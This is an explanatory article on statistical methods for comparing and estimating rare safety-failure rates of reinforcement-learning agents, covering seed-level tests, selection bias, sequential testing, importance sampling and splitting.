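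The test treats all 1,000 episodes as independent, so its result is reasonable for these ten agents but not for the methods that trained them. With a design effect of 4.3, the true standard error is about twice the one used in the test. Two identical methods would produce a statistically significant difference roughly 30% of the time instead of 5%.

Fisher's test is suitable when each seed counts as one observation. On one simulated robot, Daneshmand and colleagues found that their method reached the required reward on 3 of 10 seeds and a competing method on 5 of 10. Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.65, so the results don't show which method is more reliable.

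### Tests that treat each seed as one observation

The simplest alternative is to calculate each agent's failure percentage and compare the two sets of five percentages. Welch's t-test, which allows the methods to have different spreads, gives a p-value of 0.24 for the example.

A permutation test does not assume that failure counts follow a bell curve. If the methods were identical, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, so all 252 ways to divide the ten agents into two groups of five would be equally likely. In 68 of them, the groups differ by at least the observed 11 failures, so the p-value is 68/252, or 0.27.

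Some researchers prefer the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and so gives extreme values less influence. But two methods can have the same average failure rate even when their ranks differ, for instance if one usually produces excellent agents and occasionally a terrible one. In simulations, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the test gave many false positives when only one of the two distributions was skewed, and that adding seeds made this worse.

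Medical statisticians have tested more elaborate methods for trials that assign whole clusters of people, such as clinics or villages, to a treatment. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, simulated 864 kinds of trial with either no treatment effect or a known one. Each trial had 8 to 30 clusters, split equally between treatment and control, and the outcome affected 10% or 30% of people in the control group. The tests were meant to have a false-positive rate of 5%, and the researchers counted an actual rate above 6.4% as too high and one below 3.6% as too low.

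| Analysis | Scenarios with too many false positives | Scenarios with too few |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on one summary per cluster, equally weighted | 1% | 5% |
| Mixed-effects model | 1% | 42% |
| Generalized estimating equations | 6% | 17% |

The mixed-effects model includes a random effect for each cluster. Generalized estimating equations model the individual outcomes and correct the standard errors for correlation within clusters. The comparison uses the best-performing version of each approach, with corrections for small samples. The simple t-test kept its error rate most consistently, and when clusters were the same size it had slightly more power than the mixed-effects model. Since researchers usually run every agent for the same number of episodes, they lose little by choosing the t-test.

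Thompson and colleagues found that weighting clusters by their estimated precision produced too many false positives when events were scarce. With a prevalence of 10% and an average of ten people per cluster, the weighted t-test had this problem in 97 of 144 scenarios. The unweighted test did not have it in those scenarios, but it underestimated real effects. The study summarized each cluster by its log odds, which are undefined when a cluster has no events, so half an event and half a non-event were added to every cluster. Comparing plain failure percentages avoids the bias introduced by this adjustment.

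The simulations included trials with as few as four clusters per treatment, so their range covers five seeds per method but not three. It also doesn't cover failure rates of 2% to 4%, but the number of events per cluster may matter more than the percentage. An agent with 100 episodes would have two to four failures on average. That is between the one event per cluster that caused problems in the simulations and the five at the next larger cluster size, where the t-test worked well.

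### Pairing by seed and the sign-flip floor

When both methods use the same seeds, researchers can analyse the difference for each seed instead of comparing two separate groups. The sign-flip test is an exact test for such pairs. If the methods were equivalent, each difference would be equally likely to favour either method. Researchers therefore add up the differences under every combination of plus and minus signs and count how many totals are at least as extreme as the real one.

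With *n* pairs there are 2^*n* combinations. The result is most extreme when every pair favours the same method, and only the combination with every pair reversed is equally extreme. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2^*n*. The unpaired permutation test can reach a smaller p-value because there are more ways to rearrange the agents.

| Seeds per method | Smallest p-value, sign-flip test | Smallest p-value, permutation test |
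|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

With only five pairs, the sign-flip test cannot reach significance at 0.05, whatever the results. Low failure rates make this worse because when neither agent in a pair fails, their difference is zero, and flipping its sign changes nothing. In the example, seed 2 contributes no information, which leaves four useful pairs. All four favour the new method, but the p-value is still 0.125.

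A t-test has no such minimum p-value. Singh and colleagues used t-tests on three seeds in their Craftax study, where a t-test can give a tiny p-value if the differences happen to be similar across seeds. It can do so because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which three seeds are too few to confirm.

Pairing can make an estimate more precise if a seed that is bad for one method also tends to be bad for the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula:

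variance with pairing = variance without pairing − (2/*n*) × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two methods' results move together across seeds. Pairing doesn't help if the covariance is zero, and it makes the comparison less precise if the covariance is negative.

In Sharma's experiment, a simulated government learned tax policies with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Results from runs with the same seed had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In one version, the basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 when runs were paired by seed and −0.097 to 0.018 when they were not, so only the paired analysis showed a clear effect.

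Those correlations may be unusually high, because the two versions differed by a single policy option and Sharma found evidence that each seed led both towards similar policies. Two quite different training methods may use the same random numbers for different purposes. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars to drive in traffic, then repeated the training with the same effective configuration. In the hardest setting, the two sets of runs had four seeds in common, and on those seeds the share of episodes with very high costs differed by 11.5 percentage points. If repeating one method with the same seeds can change the results this much, sharing seeds between two methods may not align their results much.

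Pairing may help less than expected at low failure rates, even when the correlation is high. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.93, but pairing reduces the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.2 points because the new method's failures vary too little to cancel the old method's large variation. A paired t-test on five seeds also multiplies the standard error by 2.78 to get the interval, compared with about 2.31 for an unpaired test on two groups with equal spread, so pairing makes the interval about 20% wider if the correlation is close to zero.

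### Shared starting conditions

Testing every agent on the same starting conditions is usually more dependable than sharing training seeds. Both methods then face the same difficult starts. Corazza and colleagues trained agents with 50 seeds per method and tested them all on the same 50 evaluation seeds.

McNemar's test compares two individual agents on the same starting conditions, using only the episodes in which exactly one of them failed. Suppose the agents face 500 starting conditions and fail 15 and 4 times. If the first agent also failed in all four episodes where the second did, 11 episodes remain, and only the first agent failed in those. The p-value is 2/2¹¹, or 0.001, compared with 0.018 from Fisher's test. If the agents never failed in the same episode, pairing would make almost no difference.

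Pairing episodes requires a simulator that can recreate a situation exactly. Tetteh and Fleming found that one of their simulators could change the traffic at every reset regardless of the evaluation seed, so they fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for each episode. Another had no working way to set a seed, so they ran 200 unpaired episodes per agent.

### Choosing the best checkpoint or seed

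Agents can get better and worse during training, so researchers often save several checkpoints and keep the best one. If they use the same episodes to choose the checkpoint and to report its failure percentage, that percentage will tend to be too low.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 3% and each runs for 100 episodes. The checkpoint with the fewest failures would show a failure rate of 0.7% on average, and there is a 39% chance that at least one checkpoint would show no failures. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest failures therefore underestimates the failure rate, and the bias is larger for a method with more saved checkpoints, so two equally safe methods can appear to differ.

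Verma describes a language-model checkpoint that looked best on about 36 questions from each of two question sets, scoring 66.7% and 41.7%. On 500 questions from each set, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing a checkpoint on one set of episodes and reporting its failure rate on another. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses ten-episode evaluations to choose one checkpoint per seed, then runs that checkpoint for 1,000 episodes. Ten episodes are far too few to find the safest checkpoint when failures are rare, but the longer run still gives a fair estimate of the chosen checkpoint's failure rate.

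Choosing among seeds can also change the reported failure rate. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) reports safety violations for the best models from the best three seeds, judged by success rate. Such figures don't describe the average agent, but what a developer gets by training several agents and discarding the weaker ones, which may be what the developer plans to do. In the invented example, keeping only the old method's three safest agents would lower its failure percentage from 3% to 1%. For a fair comparison, each method must be used to train the same number of agents, and the agents must be selected by the same rule and then tested on new episodes.

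### Moving the threshold and testing many settings

A safety threshold can also favour one method if researchers choose it after seeing the results. One method may have many small overshoots and another a few large ones, so a small change in the threshold can reverse which method exceeds it more often. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents researchers from choosing it to favour one method. If no natural threshold exists, researchers can show the results for a range of values. Daneshmand and colleagues set their own reward requirement for two robots, and report that the comparison on those robots would be the same for any requirement within a wide range.

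Testing many tasks or settings creates more chances for a false positive. With 20 independent comparisons of identical methods, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. For eight tasks, each p-value must be below 0.00625, which the sign-flip test can reach only with nine or more pairs of seeds.

In their driving study, Tetteh and Fleming compared a standard training method with a version that adds a small reward when an image-recognition model scores the scene as safe. The table gives the share of episodes with a cost above 100, four times the budget.

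| Setting | Runs per method | Standard method | With image scores | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy traffic | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium traffic | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard traffic | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Reaching a goal | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

In hard traffic, nine of the ten seeds had a lower rate with the new method. A sign test on those seeds gives a p-value of 0.021, which is significant on its own but not after a Bonferroni correction for four settings, which would require 0.0125. The researchers are suitably cautious about the size of the improvement, because repeated training runs with the same method differed by about 7 to 8 points. They also note that the new agents more often avoided costs while achieving little, so part of the improvement may come from driving less.

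Unequal tuning can bias a comparison even when researchers report only one result per method. In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one training setting from 0.3 to 0.1 on a box-pushing task. The rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook a fourth method that had done better before the change. If developers tune their own method but run the others with default settings, they may mostly be measuring the effect of tuning.

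### Stopping when the result looks good

If researchers run a few seeds, check the p-value and add more seeds whenever it is not below 0.05, they increase the chance of a false positive, as with repeated acceptance tests on a single agent. If two methods are identical and researchers test after each equal batch of seeds, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% with five batches and about 19% with ten.

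A *confidence sequence*, which Bongers describes in *ERCIM News* (2026), avoids this problem. It gives an interval for every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value, so researchers can check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they want.

One way to build such a method resembles a bet against the claim that the new agent is no safer. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use the following procedure to compare two robot controllers:

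1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. Run one episode with each agent, and give each a result *r* of 1 if it was safe and 0 if it failed.
3. Multiply the evidence score by 1 + *ξ*(*r*_new − *r*_old), where *ξ* is a stake between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier episodes.
4. Declare the new agent better if the evidence score reaches 20. Otherwise continue until the budget runs out.

If the new agent is no safer, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the evidence score does not grow on average. The probability that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however many times the researchers check it. Researchers can build a confidence sequence by applying the same test to every possible size of difference and keeping the sizes that the evidence has not ruled out.

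For true failure rates of 4% and 2%, the best fixed stake is about 0.34. An episode in which only the old agent fails then multiplies the evidence score by 1.34, and one in which only the new agent fails multiplies it by 0.66. With this stake, the score would take about 860 episodes per agent on average to reach 20, compared with about 900 for a conventional one-sided test with 80% power. The flexible test usually takes longer than 860 episodes because nobody knows the best stake in advance.

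If researchers can set a maximum number of trials, they can use a more efficient test than an anytime-valid one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that spreads the permitted error over all the planned checks. It was used to compare two robot controllers that succeeded in 0% and 3% of simulated trials, which is statistically the same problem as comparing rare failures. The test detected the difference after 225 trials per controller, while an anytime-valid test took 329.

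All of this applies to two finished agents. Comparing training methods requires training a new agent with each method every round and using each agent's share of safe episodes as the result. The procedure in *Beyond Binary Success* accepts such fractions, but if the methods differ by 0.02 on average, the evidence score would grow by at most 2% per round, even at the highest stake of 1. Reaching 20 would then typically take at least 150 seeds per method. For rare failures, a fixed plan with about 49 seeds is more practical.

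### No significant difference and equal safety

A study with three seeds per method will rarely find a significant difference, even when the methods do differ. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of a training method with five seeds each and got a p-value of 0.1 from Welch's t-test. They calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they observed. With ten seeds each, the p-value was 0.0037.

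The interval for the difference is more informative than the p-value. Tetteh and Fleming report no detectable change in medium traffic or on the goal-reaching task. The interval for the goal-reaching task rules out an increase of more than about 2 points, but in medium traffic the new method could be 14 points worse.

To show that a new method is about as safe as an old one, researchers must first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in failure rate they would accept. The test assumes that the new method is worse by at least this margin. Researchers can reject that assumption if the upper end of the interval for the increase is below the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the new method would pass the test on the goal-reaching task but not in medium traffic.

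*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such a test to rewards, with a margin fixed in advance at 5% of the baseline's average reward. The same rule would be impractical for a failure rate of 3%, because the margin would be only 0.15 percentage points. Even if two individual agents were equally safe, a one-sided test with 80% power would need about 160,000 episodes per agent.

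A margin of one percentage point reduces the requirement to about 3,600 episodes per agent. With a design effect of 4.3, a claim about training methods needs about 15,500 episodes per method, or 155 seeds with 100 episodes each. A one-point margin is generous when the old method fails 3% of the time, because it would allow the new method to fail a third more often. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does and what benefits the new method offers.

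Developers who replace their training method repeatedly should compare each new method with the original as well as with its predecessor. If a replacement passes whenever its failure rate is less than one percentage point above its predecessor's, five replacements could all pass while the failure rate rises from 3% to nearly 8%.

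## Estimating failure rates too low to count directly

Estimating a failure rate by plain counting with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes a few thousand episodes at a failure rate of 3%. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 0.036% of episodes. At that rate, a failure occurs about once every 2,800 episodes, so observing 100 takes about 280,000 episodes. A fast simulator can run that many for one agent, but an agent that fails once in ten million episodes would need a billion.

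Two kinds of method estimate very low failure rates by making failures more common in the simulator and then correcting for that change. Importance sampling changes how often the agent faces each situation. Splitting repeatedly restarts the simulation from the episodes that came closest to failing.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a robot starts on rough ground in 1% of episodes and on smooth ground in the rest. It fails in 3.6% of rough starts and never on smooth ground, so its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.036, or 0.036%. In 10,000 ordinary episodes, researchers would expect 3.6 failures, and the relative standard error would be about 53%. With importance sampling, they would use the same number of episodes as follows:

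1. Draw rough starts more often, for example in half of the episodes. The 5,000 rough starts produce about 180 failures.
2. Give each episode a weight, which is the normal probability of its start divided by the probability used in the test. The weight is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, for a rough start and 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, for a smooth one.
3. Add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by the total number of episodes. Here 180 × 0.02 is 3.6, and 3.6/10,000 is 0.036%.

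The altered distribution of starts is called the proposal. The weights make the estimate correct on average as long as the proposal gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. In this example, the relative standard error falls to about 7%, which plain counting would need about 510,000 episodes to match.

The saving is so large because the researchers knew where the failures were. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) calls such methods "double-edged swords" because a proposal that doesn't suit the problem can perform very poorly.

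### Bumps in front of a walking robot

He and colleagues had to learn where the dangerous situations were. Their Go2 robot had to reach the end of a stretch of terrain within 30 steps. An episode failed if the robot fell, hit something hard with its body or thigh, got stuck or ran out of time. At each step, the simulator could choose among 10,000 bumps and dips, which differed in distance, sideways position, radius and height.

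The researchers trained a small neural network on earlier episodes to score how risky each bump was for the robot in its current state. The proposal favoured bumps with high scores but gave every bump some chance of being selected. Each choice had a weight, and an episode's weight was the product of the weights of its steps.

Each version of the agent ran for about 120,000 episodes. The estimated failure rate was 0.0358% for the original agent and 0.0147% for the best retrained version. In 681 matched episodes, the original agent failed and the retrained version succeeded, so the original failed at least 681 times. With plain counting, the same number of episodes would have included about 43 failures, so the proposal made failures at least about 16 times as common.

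The weights also affect the comparison between the two agents. In 335 of the matched episodes, only the retrained version failed. Its improvement could be at most 51% based on the unweighted counts, but is 59% based on the weighted estimates. The 59% figure therefore depends on the reliability of the weights as well as the number of failures.

He and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals for these estimates but did not check any of them against a direct count. They ran about 1.3 million weighted episodes for the eleven versions in their main table of results, and a direct count with the original agent would have added only about a fifth to that, or 280,000 ordinary episodes. Bootstrap intervals are a weaker check because they would not reveal a kind of failure that the proposal rarely produced.

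### A confident underestimate

Suppose the invented robot also slips in one of every 5,000 starts on smooth ground. Its true failure rate is then about 0.056% instead of 0.036%. The researchers don't know about the slips, and they draw rough starts in 95% of their 10,000 episodes to see as many failures as possible.

Only 500 episodes now start on smooth ground, and there is a 90% chance that none includes a slip. When that happens, the estimate is about 0.036%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.032% to 0.040%. The interval is narrow because all the observed failures have similar small weights, but it excludes the true rate.

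Most of the remaining evaluations contain one slip. Its weight is 0.99/0.05, or 19.8, which is more than the combined weight of all the failures on rough ground. This raises the estimate to about 0.23%, four times the true rate. The method is still correct on average, but only because a few large overestimates balance many underestimates. Its true variance is seven times that of plain counting, although the relative error calculated from the data would be about 5% in nine evaluations out of ten.

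*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen even in a simple case. A quantity follows a bell curve and is unsafe if it goes above an upper limit or below a lower one. The proposal is a bell curve centred on the upper limit, so it almost never produces values below the lower limit. The estimate then settles at the probability of exceeding the upper limit alone, and the reported error stays small.

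For example, take a quantity with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and limits of −3.6 and 4. The true failure rate is about 0.019%, but the estimate would settle near 0.003%, a sixth of that. The same problem could occur with a temperature that must stay within a range if researchers looked only for overheating.

How much a missed failure region matters depends on what the estimate is for. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example in which 1,000 samples almost certainly miss one of two failure regions, and the estimate is about 46% too low. It calls this error arguably acceptable because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. That is reasonable when deciding whether a risk is nearer one in a million or one in a billion. But if an agent's estimated failure rate is below a safety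 limit by less than a factor of two, an error of this size could hide a true rate above the limit.

### Protecting against missed failures

A common precaution is to draw some episodes from the original distribution. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) calls this defensive importance sampling and notes that it limits the worst-case variance. If a tenth of the starts come from the original distribution, no start can have a weight above 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture to bound the weights when certifying a low failure probability.

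The limit is much less useful if the proposal changes something at every step. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out that limiting the weight of each step does not usefully limit the product of those weights. If each step's weight can be as high as 10, the weight of a 30-step episode could in principle reach 10³⁰. The proposal for the four-legged robot also changes something at every step, which is another reason to want a direct count.

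An estimate can be unstable with a fixed number of samples even when its variance is finite. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, where they design proposals whose variance is guaranteed to be finite. For example, the proposal with 95% rough starts has finite variance because its weights never exceed 19.8, but its estimates can still be unstable.

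Arief and colleagues estimate a cautious upper bound on the failure rate rather than the rate itself. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around every failure, then estimate the probability of landing inside it. A poor classifier makes the bound too high, which is safer than too low. But the bound is guaranteed only if every situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That may be true of following a car too closely, but a walking robot might trip over a low bump and step cleanly over a higher one.

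### Splitting

Splitting avoids having to guess which situations are dangerous. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For the robot with a speed limit of 10, it could work like this:

1. Run 1,000 episodes and find the speed that a tenth of them reached, such as 7.
2. Keep those 100 episodes. Restart copies of them from the moment they first reached 7, with new random numbers, until there are 1,000 again.
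3. Find the speed that a tenth of the new batch reached, such as 8.6, and restart from there in the same way.
4. Count how many episodes in the third batch exceed 10.

If a tenth of the third batch exceed the limit, the estimated failure rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The first factor is the probability that an episode reaches 7. The second is the probability that an episode that has reached 7 also reaches 8.6, and the third is the probability that an episode that has reached 8.6 also exceeds 10. Each is large enough to estimate from 1,000 episodes.

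The idea dates from 1951, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). Engineers often call it subset simulation. Mathematicians use the name adaptive multilevel splitting for the version that chooses its levels from the data. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats these as two names for one method. Some versions move in smaller steps, such as the one in *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018), which repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring episode with a new episode that branches off from a higher-scoring one.

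Restarting an episode partway through helps only if chance still affects the rest of it. If the starting conditions determine the whole episode, researchers instead make small random changes to the starts of the surviving episodes and keep the new starts whose episodes still reach the current level. This produces batches of similar episodes, which carry less information than independent ones. Arief and colleagues explain that the precision of the estimate then depends on how quickly the changes produce genuinely different episodes.

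The table shows how much splitting would save if the episodes at each level were independent, with equal batches and the same probability of passing each level.

| True failure rate | Levels | Probability of passing each level | Reduction in episodes for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 | 0.17 | 1.7 times |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.1 | 12 times |
| 0.001% | 5 | 0.1 | 440 times |

In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller than the ideal. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that for a failure rate of 0.001%, splitting typically needs 100,000 samples and plain counting 10 million, a 100-fold reduction. At a failure rate of 3%, even the ideal reduction would hardly justify the extra work.

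### When the monitored quantity is a good guide

Splitting suits a monitored quantity with a threshold because the quantity shows how close a safe episode came to failing. A speed of 9 is nearer the limit than a speed of 6, so speeds below the limit can serve as intermediate levels. A record of only "safe" or "failed" has no such levels. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about software agents. An agent either has or hasn't deleted important data, and learning a score for how close it came would require examples of the rare event.

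Splitting works poorly when the quantity can jump past the threshold without rising through the intermediate levels. Suppose gradual acceleration takes the robot over its speed limit in 0.1% of episodes, and in another 0.05% a sudden slip takes it straight from 6 to 12. Reaching an intermediate speed does not make a slip more likely. The first batch of 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no slip, and the later batches concentrate on episodes in which the robot was already going fast. The estimate would then usually be close to 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.15%.

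The same thing can happen with two gradual routes to failure. If one is more common at low levels and the other is more dangerous at high levels, early selection may remove the dangerous route before the procedure reaches the high levels. Larger batches reduce this risk. Repeating the whole procedure with new random numbers helps detect the loss, because estimates that disagree by more than expected suggest that some repetitions are losing a route.

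With enough episodes, splitting can also find several kinds of failure that nobody specified in advance. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) uses it for self-driving software partly for this reason and partly because it does not require a model of where the failures lie.

When no measured quantity is a good guide to failure, researchers can try to learn one. Wang and colleagues score each case by its position relative to known failures in a neural network's internal representation. On a test with distorted images of handwritten digits, their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation. However, the method needs labelled failures to start with, so it is not much help with an agent that nobody has seen fail.

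### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found a way to obtain those examples, in an early demonstration of importance sampling on agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. In one task, an agent drove a simulated car and failed an episode if the car hit a wall. In the other, a simulated humanoid had to remain standing and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes.

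Too few failures occur at that rate to train a predictor. But earlier versions of the same agent had failed much more often, and the researchers already had those episodes from training. They trained a neural network on them to predict failure from the starting conditions (the shape of the track for the car, the initial pose for the humanoid), the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

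This works if weak and strong agents have trouble with the same starts. The predictor only needs to learn how much riskier some starts are than others. Its estimate of the overall failure rate can be wrong, because doubling every prediction would leave the proposal distribution unchanged.

To build the proposal, the researchers drew a start from the original distribution and accepted it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. A start with a 4% predicted risk was twice as likely to be accepted as one with a 1% predicted risk. Uesato and colleagues proved that the square root gives the lowest variance when the predictions are correct and the same start can lead to either success or failure. For the invented robot with occasional slips, this rule would draw rough starts in 12% of episodes. Compared with plain counting, the variance would be slightly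 less than half as large, whereas drawing rough starts in 95% of episodes made it seven times as large.

The researchers used the predictor to find a single failure and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. To find a failure, they repeatedly tested the start with the highest predicted risk in a large random sample.

| Task | Purpose | Episodes, plain testing | Episodes, with predictor | Saving |
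|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving | Estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | Estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The results for finding a failure are medians over five agents, so the savings don't exactly equal the ratio of the two columns beside them. Estimation saves much less than search because a search needs only one start that leads to failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion. A factor of three is also a loose target, since any estimate from 1% to 9% would count as correct for a true rate of 3%.

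These savings are more convincing than most because Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates separately, using 5 million ordinary episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. This showed them how often the estimates were wrong, which a small reported error would not have shown.

In another test, the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Plain testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. Using the predictor, they chose a version that failed less than a third as often as the one they would have chosen by plain testing.

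The main weakness is that a strong agent may fail in ways that its weaker versions never did. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain testing alongside importance sampling and, if plain testing finds several failures, using its estimate instead. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it only helps if the new kind of failure is common enough for plain testing to find.

They rejected splitting because their failure signal was a plain yes or no. But the humanoid's failures were defined by a threshold on its head height, which was monitored, so the lowest head height in an episode would have been an obvious score for splitting. It might have been a poor one if the humanoid stands at full height until it suddenly topples.

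Yang and colleagues later applied the same approach to much rarer events, estimating how often a language model produces a particular kind of text by chance. They sample from a copy of the model with its weights adjusted to make that text more likely. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the work of adjusting the model. With 128 samples per estimate from a small model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. These estimates are imprecise, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no such events.

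### Small gains at a few percent

He and colleagues used plain counting for their simulated tasks with failure rates above 1%. Their only weighted test in this range used a real robot arm, where each trial takes time and effort. The arm had to put a banana on a plate, and the researchers drew 50 starting positions from a proposal distribution that favoured risky ones.

They report an effective sample size of only 12.44, but this doesn't necessarily mean weighting made the test much worse. It measures how uneven the weights are over all trials, and uneven weights do little harm if the large ones mostly belong to successful trials. The interval for the failure rate is more relevant. For one version of the agent, the estimate was 6.05%, with a 95% interval of 1.83% to 11.93%. Plain counting would need about 85 trials for an interval of that width, so weighting saved perhaps 35 trials. Even that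 saving is uncertain, because an interval based on so few failures is unreliable.

### Seeds, simulators and near misses

Importance sampling and splitting estimate the failure rate of one agent in one simulator more precisely. Only more training runs reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate the same training method would produce with another seed. The intervals that He and colleagues report leave out variation between seeds.

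Errors in the simulator also remain. The 0.036% failure rate in the first example is based on 1% of starts being on rough ground. If the true share is 3%, the failure rate is 0.108%, and no number of simulated episodes would reveal the mistake. Similarly, the walking robot's rate is based on every listed bump and dip being equally likely. Real ground is unlikely to follow that pattern, so the rate is more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often a robot would fall outdoors.

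A cheaper alternative is to extrapolate from near misses without simulating any failures. For the robot with a speed limit of 10, researchers could fit the generalized Pareto model to all peak speeds above 8 and use it to calculate how often the speed would exceed 10. Suppose 50 of 500 episodes peak above 8, by 0.4 on average. The estimated failure rate then depends on the shape of the tail:

| Shape *ξ* | Estimated failure rate |
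|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.001% |
| 0 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 0.17% |

The highest estimate is about 135 times the lowest. Fifty peaks are too few to choose between these shapes, because the standard error of the shape is about 0.14. The model could also fit every near miss well and still be wrong beyond the limit. If a backup brake engages at 9.5, for example, data from speeds between 8 and 9 can't show how well it works. Splitting would at least test the brake by running simulated robots past 9.5.
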